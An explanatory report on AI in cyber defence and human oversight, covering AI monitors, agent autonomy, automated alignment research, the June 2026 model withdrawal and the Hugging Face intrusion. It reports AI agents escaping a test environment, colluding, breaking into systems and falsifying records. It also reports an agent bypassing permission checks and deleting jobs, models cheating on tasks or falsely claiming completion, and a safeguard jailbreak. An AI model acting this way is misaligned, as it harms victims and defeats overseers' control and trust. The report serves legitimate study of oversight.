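Attackers can break into an organisation through AI tools it trusts. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the hackers spent months preparing, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

People disagree about how much the AI contributed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps. On this view, the theft matters because the victim had AI, and it does not prove that attackers' AI has become unstoppable. Even if Segal is right, the thieves, who had already spent months on deception, might have found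 another way without the tool.

The theft matters for defensive AI even if the hijacked tool had another purpose. To contain an intrusion, a defensive system needs permission to lock accounts, change firewall rules and disconnect machines, and anyone who took it over would have those powers too. The more an organisation lets the system do without approval, the more an attacker gains by capturing it. Requiring a person's approval for the most damaging actions therefore protects against a hijacked AI as well as a mistaken one.

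### The four signs in cyber defence

AI still takes only a small share of consequential actions without approval. It runs an enormous number of searches on its own, but searches don't change anything. Cyber Shield will probably raise that share, because its first phase is meant to block attacks at machine speed.

Where people review AI's work, they have so far checked it carefully enough to reject some of it. Reviewers in Glasswing rejected nearly one serious finding in ten, and curl's maintainers rejected more than half of the reports they received through OSS Scanner. They had time to be careful because they let unreviewed reports accumulate. A security team cannot let an intrusion wait, so Glasswing offers little reassurance that people would be as careful when approving an AI's actions during an attack.

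Switching off the AI would also do more harm at some steps than at others. If Mozilla lost access to Mythos tomorrow, the 271 repairs would stay in Firefox, but the team would find new flaws more slowly. An organisation that relied on AI agents to contain intrusions would be exposed within minutes. Anthropic's withdrawal of Mythos 5 in June gives defenders reason to take the possibility of losing access seriously.

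Whether people could still do the work themselves is the hardest of the four to judge. Maintainers still write, test or at least approve repairs, which keeps them in practice. Marriott wants to know early on how organisations will reinvest in their staff the time that AI saves, and nobody has yet given a good answer. But skill may not be enough. A commentary published by RUSI, a defence research institute in London, argues that human experts cannot simply substitute for the new tools, so defenders will need access to them to meet a new minimum standard of defence. If so, a team could keep every skill it had in 2025 and still be unable to go back to working without AI, because attackers would give it less time than it had then.

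## AI oversight of AI in practice

AI developers are as short of time as network defenders, because their own agents produce more actions and code than people can read. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for other cases in about 481 million transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending five minutes on each would have needed almost 400 years of full-time work.

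The same investigation shows how such a search can fail. An earlier, quicker AI search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic came across them only while collecting files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth break-in among them. Rechecking the transcripts the AI had already examined would not have revealed that break-in.

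### What a monitor reads and when people see a case

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor looks for mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. When it finds one, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or send the case to a person.

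In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that covers more than 99.9% of the traffic between its coding agents and their users. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, this includes the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, the tools it used and the results. People see only the interactions that look problematic. AiNews reports that the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of agent runs and flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes. It caught every incident that employees had reported, as well as others that would have gone unnoticed.

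This is good evidence that a monitor can show people more than they would find alone. But employees report only what they happen to notice, so matching their reports is an easy test. OpenAI could not yet say with confidence how much the monitor missed in real traffic, according to IT Brief UK.

By October, OpenAI had put more automated steps between the agent and the person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers. The first is a set of activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. A reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and then people respond.

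Anthropic also filters cases before people see them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, a second automated stage removes false alarms, so only about 50 of the many transcripts flagged each week reach researchers. These monitors work "offline", meaning they read a transcript after the agent has acted. Researchers therefore cannot stop that action, although they can try to prevent the next one.

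A monitor also has to be running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but that monitor was not in use at the time. For about eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that block dangerous biological requests were off for the outside companies that supply it with human feedback. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody saw a sudden drop in alerts. Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts it had kept, and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

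### How far people can rely on the monitors

Most monitors depend on what a model writes, and models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

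Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is working on a replacement. Some of its tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and they already feed monitors Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The older method may therefore weaken before its replacement is ready.

METR has done several reviews of Anthropic's case that its models are safe. In the March and October 2026 reviews, it agreed with the conclusion more than with the argument. In March, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 helping to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and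 suspected there was more.

Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that METR's best guess was also "low", mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not sure that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

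Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their reasoning still matters for human control. If people are safe mainly because the models are not yet capable of great harm, each better model will make them less safe unless monitoring improves at least as quickly.

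### When people stop approving each step

With coding agents, which write and run software, people give up approval one step at a time. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 5. At level 2, the developer approves each set of code changes. At level 3, the agent can run commands, and the developer approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, the agent plans, writes and tests by itself, and the developer reviews only the finished result. At level 5, the agent also chooses its own maintenance tasks, while people set policies and handle exceptions.

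An agent's level depends on how people use it, so the same product can work at level 2 for one developer and level 4 for another. Jha and colleagues consider the move to level 4 an important change for security, because a flaw can then reach shared systems before anyone checks it.

Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests they approve, makes it tempting to have an AI review them instead. If an agent asks for permission 60 times a day and the developer spends 20 seconds on each request, reviewing them takes 20 minutes a day. With ten agents, it takes three hours and twenty minutes, and most people would start approving requests without reading them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a developer with a single agent would see one about every 17 working days, and every harmless request in between makes careful reading seem less worthwhile.

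A developer who approves 95% of an agent's requests may have stopped reading them, or the agent may nearly always be right. The time spent on each decision would help distinguish the two cases, as would a harmless test request that any attentive reader would refuse.

Some people choose to accept AI-written code with little inspection or understanding of it, a practice Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding" in 2025. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications, in the broader sense the term has since acquired, that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. The figure shows that an application can work well enough to release and still be insecure, but it does not by itself show that people would have written safer code.

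An accident at Anthropic shows what can happen when nobody approves an agent's steps. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with a setting that skips permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The monitors did not cover these agents, so Anthropic learned of the deletion from its effects. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to remove only its own, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added automatic controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing the permission checks.

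Automated approval of this kind takes a decision away from a person, but that person may have been approving requests without reading them. Software that blocks even half of all harmful commands is safer than a developer who approves everything, but it could be less safe than one who still reads each request.

Automation can also give a person time to review requests carefully. If software clears 590 of the 600 daily requests and sends the ten most doubtful to the developer, who spends two minutes on each, the review still takes only 20 minutes. This works only if the harmful requests are among those ten, which the developer cannot tell without checking the rest.

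### AI that does alignment research

The next step is for AI to do the research that makes AI safe. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes models that already write code for experiments, run the experiments and plot the results under some human supervision. Anthropic has also automated much of the search for "jailbreaks", or ways of getting a model to give forbidden help. In February 2026 it set a goal of matching everything that the hundreds of people in its reward programme could find against its chemical and biological safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal in October, almost three months early. The standard for that comparison was what people could find, so a future system could be measured the same way only if people were still searching.

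AI has also begun to comment on the safety case. In a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models, including Claude.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this path could lead a company to release a dangerous model even if no AI system tries to deceive anyone. The research has to end in an overall judgement of whether the next model is safe. Nobody can test this directly by putting the model where it could do serious harm, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and must decide how much these reveal. Such decisions have no clear right answer, and people make them badly in systematic ways. The paper gives four reasons why people would miss more errors in AI research than in human research:

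1. Training rewards AI systems for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that judges overlook.
2. AI systems make mistakes that people would not. An agent might, for example, give a test for scheming a file name that tells the tested model what the test is for.
3. A solution for AI far more capable than people may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.
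4. Systems that share training data and methods make correlated errors, so several results can be wrong together.

The sheer volume of AI research adds to all of these, because people have to review it in a hurry.

The fourth problem can mislead people even when no paper contains a mistake. Suppose researchers start with a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Ten AI-written papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore provide no evidence either way. The chance is then about 5%, roughly fifty times as high.

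Current models already make some of the simpler errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests that used impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. People can usually catch such errors today, but they may not be able to when the task is to judge a safety argument.

Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he accepts that people struggle to judge conceptual research, which they can evaluate mostly just by thinking about it. But much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging through experiments. He proposes automating that part first. Many AIs could then work on better ways for people to evaluate AI, such as making models more transparent and testing methods for detecting deception.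 People would use these methods when automating the conceptual part.

In this plan, AI labour strengthens human judgement before people have to rely on it for the hardest questions. Carlsmith also distinguishes automation from "hand-off", the point where people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or sound. People could let automated research run without approving each step, but still evaluate results as they arrive and intervene when something looks wrong.

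The disagreement is about whether experiments can correct mistakes in time. Carlsmith relies on the record of ordinary science. Bowkis and colleagues reply that science has often corrected itself only after long periods of error, as when physicists accepted for decades that light travels through an invisible "aether". An overly optimistic safety assessment could put a dangerous model into use before anyone finds the mistake. They also think that alignment experiments themselves require hard judgements about what a test result reveals, so the part that Carlsmith would automate first may be harder to check than it looks.

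This is a strong objection to relying on AI-written safety assessments, but a weak one to using AI to improve how people check research. Some of that improvement can be measured. Bowkis and colleagues themselves suggest giving non-experts questions that experts can answer, then testing whether AI assistance brings the non-experts' answers closer to the experts'. Carlsmith's plan would look much better if such experiments succeeded on questions like those in a safety assessment.

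Researchers who want to automate AI safety research admit that they have no test for when a model is ready to do it. The researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model can be trusted to do this research independently. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks building a trustworthy AI researcher as good as human researchers is much easier than aligning a superhuman system directly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that training discourages models from pointing out faults in their own work, but that there may be no better option if progress speeds up.

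### Extending human oversight or replacing it

AI monitors extend human oversight where they direct people to things that nobody would otherwise have seen. They replace it where people used to check something and now take the monitor's word for it. Most monitoring of internal agents is of the first kind, since nobody ever read millions of transcripts. Replacement is more likely in approving commands, dismissing flagged cases and judging research, all of which people can do themselves when there is less of it. The following records would help to tell which is happening:

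| Record | If monitors extend oversight | If monitors replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that the monitor passed | People read a random sample | Nobody reads them |
| Verdicts on flagged cases | People sometimes overrule the monitor and say why | People nearly always agree within seconds |
| Tests with known misbehaviour | People design new cases and track what the monitor misses | AI systems design and grade the tests |
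| Work that people have no time to review | It waits | It goes ahead once the monitor passes it |

The first record matters because people who read only flagged cases can count false alarms but not misses. A small random sample of passed transcripts would reveal common failures but few rare ones. If people read 50 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of passed transcripts contain a problem. To have a 95% chance of finding misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 transcripts, they would have to read about 300,000, which would take 115 years at 50 a week. People therefore also need to test the monitor on known misbehaviour, although it may catch planted cases more easily than real ones if it shares the blind spots of the model it watches.

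In 2026 Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, so it was still willing to stop some of its work. It then built a new classifier to monitor them, which allowed it to restart most of them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that some high-risk environments stayed paused until people could review them, while others were waiting for a better classifier.

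A company that switched off its AI monitors could not replace them with people at the present volume of work. It would have to either run fewer agents and fall behind its rivals, or run them unmonitored. It depends on the monitors because it runs so many agents, and the choice becomes harder each month if it keeps adding more.

Outsiders can see few of these records. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and private information about how they monitor AI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic has since proposed publishing figures on how well people can oversee its agents and intervene in their actions. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also promises to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that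 of its own risk teams.

Giving an outside assessor access does not by itself let the public check the assessor's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That assessment covered the speed of AI research rather than monitoring, but an assessment of monitoring under the same terms would have the same problem. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on the missing evidence, so readers at least knew where they had to take its word.

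## Two cases in 2026 when defenders lost access to AI

Twice in the summer of 2026, defenders lost access to AI without warning, which tested how far they depended on it. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. In July, Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion and first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work.

### The June withdrawal

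Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 blocked fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the sequence:

- 9 June: Anthropic releases both models.
- 12 June: The US Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using them, wherever they live. Anthropic cannot check users' nationality in real time, so it disables both models for everyone.
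- 26 June: The department allows a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: The department lifts the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21pm on a Friday and covered even the company's own foreign employees. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the order took little away from attackers, but Anthropic was not a neutral judge.

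Customers had little reason to expect the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls it novel because the department treated an AI model itself as subject to export control and treated remote use of the model as an export. Three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had said that remote access to software was not an export. One customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

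### Who lost what

Reports disagree about who lost access, partly because "Mythos" can mean either of two models. Project Glasswing's first 50 or so partners already had the older model, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* says 200 firms kept their access, but the article describes roughly 200 firms losing access.

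Only some organisations seem to have lost access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, says that "some" organisations kept Mythos Preview. Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, confirmed that they had. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept the model, so 200 is an upper limit on the number of organisations that lost it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost the place in Glasswing that Anthropic had offered it.

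Two anonymous sources told Defense One that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, had lost access to Mythos 5 (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. But a US official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, no longer had Mythos because their permission came through Glasswing. Both accounts could be true if different teams had different arrangements. TechSpot reported that the UK AI Security Institute lost access to systems it was evaluating, so the order also interrupted safety testing.

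Most ordinary users lost less defensive help than the word "shutdown" suggests. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) explains that Fable 5 already passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, and IBTimes UK reports that security teams fell back on it.

### Predicted harm and measured harm

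Security specialists expected serious consequences. On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent the government an open letter asking it to lift the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) counted more than a hundred signers, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150. The signers argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

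Others worried about America's allies. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, pointed out that American companies depend on the defences of banks and other partners abroad. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders have to follow policies that attackers can ignore.

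These were predictions, and neither the signers nor the news reports identified a break-in or a late repair caused by the loss of the models. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, came closest to describing an actual loss when she told Bloomberg Government that the halt would cut short an early period of experiment, when companies were still learning what such models could do for security.

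The lack of measured harm is weak evidence that defenders can manage without models like these. Hardly anyone can come to depend on a model in three days. Removing Mythos Preview would have been a harder test because the first partners had used it for two months, but at least some of them kept it. Open-source maintainers were also already far behind in repairing the flaws that Glasswing had reported, so a shortage of newly found flaws was not what held defenders back. Some harm could also have gone unnoticed, since a bank may still not know about a dangerous flaw that Mythos 5 would have found in its software in June.

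When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it was also less useful for some of this work. Anthropic had added a classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the method Amazon found. It stops that method more than 99% of the time, but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings, had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

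The government can also bring the restrictions back. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments Anthropic made in return for their removal: to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

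### Dependence on a few suppliers

Aybars Tuncdogan had described the risk shortly before the order, in RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*. He compares AI to earlier hacking tools, such as Metasploit, which became widely available in the 2000s. Both attackers and defenders used them, and human skill still mattered. Tuncdogan expects AI to follow the same course, so he thinks defenders will need it. A few outside companies will probably supply the best tools, and access could then depend on those companies' policies, prices and safety rules, and on export controls.

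Confidentiality is a second problem. To check a power station's software, for example, a defender may have to give source code and system plans to the AI supplier. The supplier's security, staff and future owners then affect Britain's national security.

Tuncdogan does not think Britain can build everything itself. He proposes that it use the best commercial tools for less sensitive work and develop British and open-source tools for the rest. A British-run platform could send each task to a suitable model and switch models if a supplier became unreliable. Organisations that used both kinds of tool could report which flaws the British ones missed, so the government would know where to invest.

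On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the US government. The US government was therefore restricting the newest models of two leading suppliers at once. A platform that could switch between the two suppliers would still have had their older models, but it would have offered little protection to a defender who needed the newest ones.

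Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that such orders could drive users towards Chinese companies, which would control access in their own way. An open-weight model from any country reduces the risk of losing access, and Hugging Face used one a few weeks later.

### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

The intruders were OpenAI's AI agents. The company was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

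OpenAI did not know this while the attack was under way. It made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about passwords and keys that its own investigation had found exposed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had the authority to stop the test at any moment, but during those days it lacked the knowledge to use it.

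Hugging Face used AI first to detect the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models sort the company's security alerts, and that they exposed the break-in by linking several of them. But according to noze's summary of a later Hugging Face technical report, several security tools had produced alerts that the system gave too low a priority, so nobody pieced them together in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts to involve a person sooner, with serious ones now reaching a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

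It then used AI agents to work out what the intruders had done. The agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions, reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and keys involved, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

At two minutes an action, one person would need about 570 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work, to read 17,000 actions. Twenty people could finish in less than four working days, but they would still have to combine their findings. Most of the actions had failed (Fortune, 2026), and an experienced investigator would skip many of them, but would first have to work out which ones mattered. Hugging Face's report groups the actions into about 6,280 clusters, and reading one action from each would take about 210 hours.

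### When the safeguards blocked the defenders

Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, but the suppliers' safeguards blocked the large amounts of real attack code that investigators had to submit. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the technical report identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Fable had returned with a new, stricter classifier only days before the attack. That classifier may have contributed to the problem, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Opus's safeguards blocked the code too.

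The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. No supplier could block the work, and the records, which contained stolen passwords and keys, stayed inside the company. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let the team work "without asking anyone’s permission". Delangue has an interest in saying this because his business is built on open models. But OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security work, which suggests that OpenAI also saw a problem. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

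The substitute was available partly through luck. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only in mid-June, and Forlini cites a report that it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two months earlier, the team would have had to use an older open model, which might not have been good enough. Hugging Face also had the hardware to run GLM-5.2 and staff who work with such models every day, while a hospital or water company would probably have neither.

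### Why the damage was limited

Hugging Face found that the intruders had obtained five datasets of solutions to hacking tests. It found no loss of customer data and no tampering with the models and software it publishes. AI analysis helped the company reach these findings, but it does not explain why the damage was small.

People stopped the intrusion by cutting off network access. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies, because code left over from OpenAI's test looked just like real attack tools. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the intrusion, argues in a post for SANS, a security training organisation, that such a rebuild is better than trying to reconstruct every step of an attack like this one. It also works when no human or AI fully understands what the attacker did.

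The agents' goals also mattered. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how a program was scoring their test. A criminal group with four days inside the same systems might have encrypted the company's data or sold it.

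METR's investigators also depended on AI. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and collected about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts METR assessed, the attacking agents had falsified small parts of the record. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. Anyone without such access would have struggled to check OpenAI's account independently.

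### Who could switch the defence off

| | June withdrawal | July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Who could cut defenders off | The US government, through Anthropic | AI suppliers, through automatic safeguards |
| What defenders lost | Two models released three days earlier | Commercial models for analysing attack data |
| What they used instead | Claude Opus 4.8 or, in some cases, Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines |
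| Harm traced to the loss | None reported | None reported beyond the need to change models |

The June order is evidence that people will be able to switch defensive AI off. A government official signed a letter, and within hours a company had disabled its best models worldwide. But this was an easy case, because few people had come to rely on those models. Even so, more than a hundred executives and specialists objected within two days, arguing mainly that defenders needed the AI. If people had relied on the models for a year, the official would have faced much stronger objections, and switching the models off could have done real harm.

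People kept control in both cases, but not the defenders, whose access depended on officials in Washington and on rules the suppliers had written. In July, even the suppliers' control was partly nominal. People had decided what the safeguards should block, but software applied those rules to Hugging Face without anyone considering whether this user was an investigator. A supplier can offer a way to request an exception, but Lee argues that defenders should not count on getting one in the middle of an attack. Running a model on the defender's own machines solves that problem but gives attackers the same freedom, and this tradeoff is central to the debate over open access.

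Hugging Face's response also supports the more hopeful view of defensive AI. The AI read more than people could have read in the time available and gave them an account they could act on. People made the most important decisions, which were to cut off the network and rebuild the machines. They could have taken both measures without AI, but delegating the reading left them better informed when they decided.

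The known substitutes in both cases were other AI models, so neither case shows that defenders could manage without AI. The industry responded by calling for more use of AI. In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urged a worldwide surge in defence, using AI to fix weaknesses that have built up over years. Those fixes would remain in place if defenders lost access to AI again.

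Two cases cannot show how often defenders lose access to AI, or what would happen if they lost all of it. Both became known because they involved famous companies, and Hugging Face was unusually well prepared to switch models. Nobody measured whether using AI had made its analysts less skilled, or how well they would have done without it. Researchers could test the second question by giving the July records to two teams of analysts, one with AI and one without, and comparing how long each took and what each missed.

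## Crisis response: historical cases and simulated crises

Hugging Face's staff had days to work out what the intruders had done, and they could undo most of the damage by rebuilding machines. An officer watching a missile warning may have a few minutes, and nobody can take back a retaliatory strike. People in charge during a crisis also have poor information, because reports conflict and an enemy may be trying to deceive them. If they wait for better information, people may die, or a bank that a loan would have saved may fail. A crisis is the hardest case for human control because the pressure to let a machine act is greatest when a mistake would do the most harm and people have the least time to check for one.

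### Three crises before modern AI

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases, the crews had the formal authority to hold fire. According to the British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to recognise threats but not to spot false alarms. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

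Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 Iraq War, while the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. Suppose a classifier recognised every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. Of its 50 alarms, 41 would be false. An operator told that the classifier was right about 99.9% of aircraft would trust those alarms far too much. The Patriot followed fixed rules that engineers could inspect and correct, so we cannot tell from its record how often a present-day AI model would make such mistakes, or whether anyone could find out why.

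In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had orders to pass such warnings to his superiors. He reported a false alarm instead, and he was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles. Petrov later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* treats his decision as an act of disobedience and raises the question of whether a military AI system could allow for similar disobedience.

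Petrov's success is a single case, so it cannot show how reliably people recognise false alarms. An officer who dismissed a warning of a real attack would also have been following a hunch, and Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning he saw. Present-day AI could also give an officer fewer reasons to doubt a warning. Petrov saw a bare warning that looked odd. The US military's plan for sharing information between its forces, which also covers nuclear command and communications, relies on AI to organise and analyse reports before a commander decides. That commander might see a coherent account in which the AI had already explained the oddity away.

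The stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a more encouraging precedent. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, an automated program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

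The five-second pause was too short for people to deliberate, but long enough to interrupt the cycle. Many individual shares, which had no such common pause, kept falling for several minutes, and a few traded for a cent. After the market closed, people made the harder judgement of which trades to cancel. They cancelled those at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices before the worst of the fall.

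The exchange could stop that market for everyone, and none of the trading programs was trying to bypass the pause. The crash is therefore good evidence for automatic pauses when software accidentally gets out of control, but poor evidence about AI systems that resist being stopped or about harm that nobody can reverse afterwards.

### Financial crises at machine speed

In the next market panic, a five-second trading pause may not be enough. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that AI could compress a crisis that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours. When a shock comes, each bank must decide whether to stay, by holding or buying assets, or to run, by selling them and hoarding cash. The first bank to run gets the best prices and the last may go bankrupt, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

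AI systems reach a decision faster than people, and they may all reach the same one, because banks buy them from a few suppliers that use similar training data. They could absorb a shock by all staying in the market, or they could all sell at once. Small disturbances would become rarer and large ones more severe, so a regulator who watched only day-to-day price movements might conclude that AI had made the financial system safer. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects most public authorities to run the same few models as the banks. The exception is the Bank of Korea, which has its own platform and uses a Korean model.

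This theory describes a kind of crisis that has not yet happened, though people can already cause a very fast bank run without AI. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's collapse.

When a bank run speeds up, the bank can fail before the authorities respond. For example, a hypothetical bank has $10 billion in cash, and officials need three hours to agree on an emergency loan. If customers withdraw $2 billion an hour, the bank still has $4 billion when the loan arrives. If they withdraw $2 billion every ten minutes, it runs out after 50 minutes, and the officials, who still have full authority to lend, cannot agree on a loan in time to save it.

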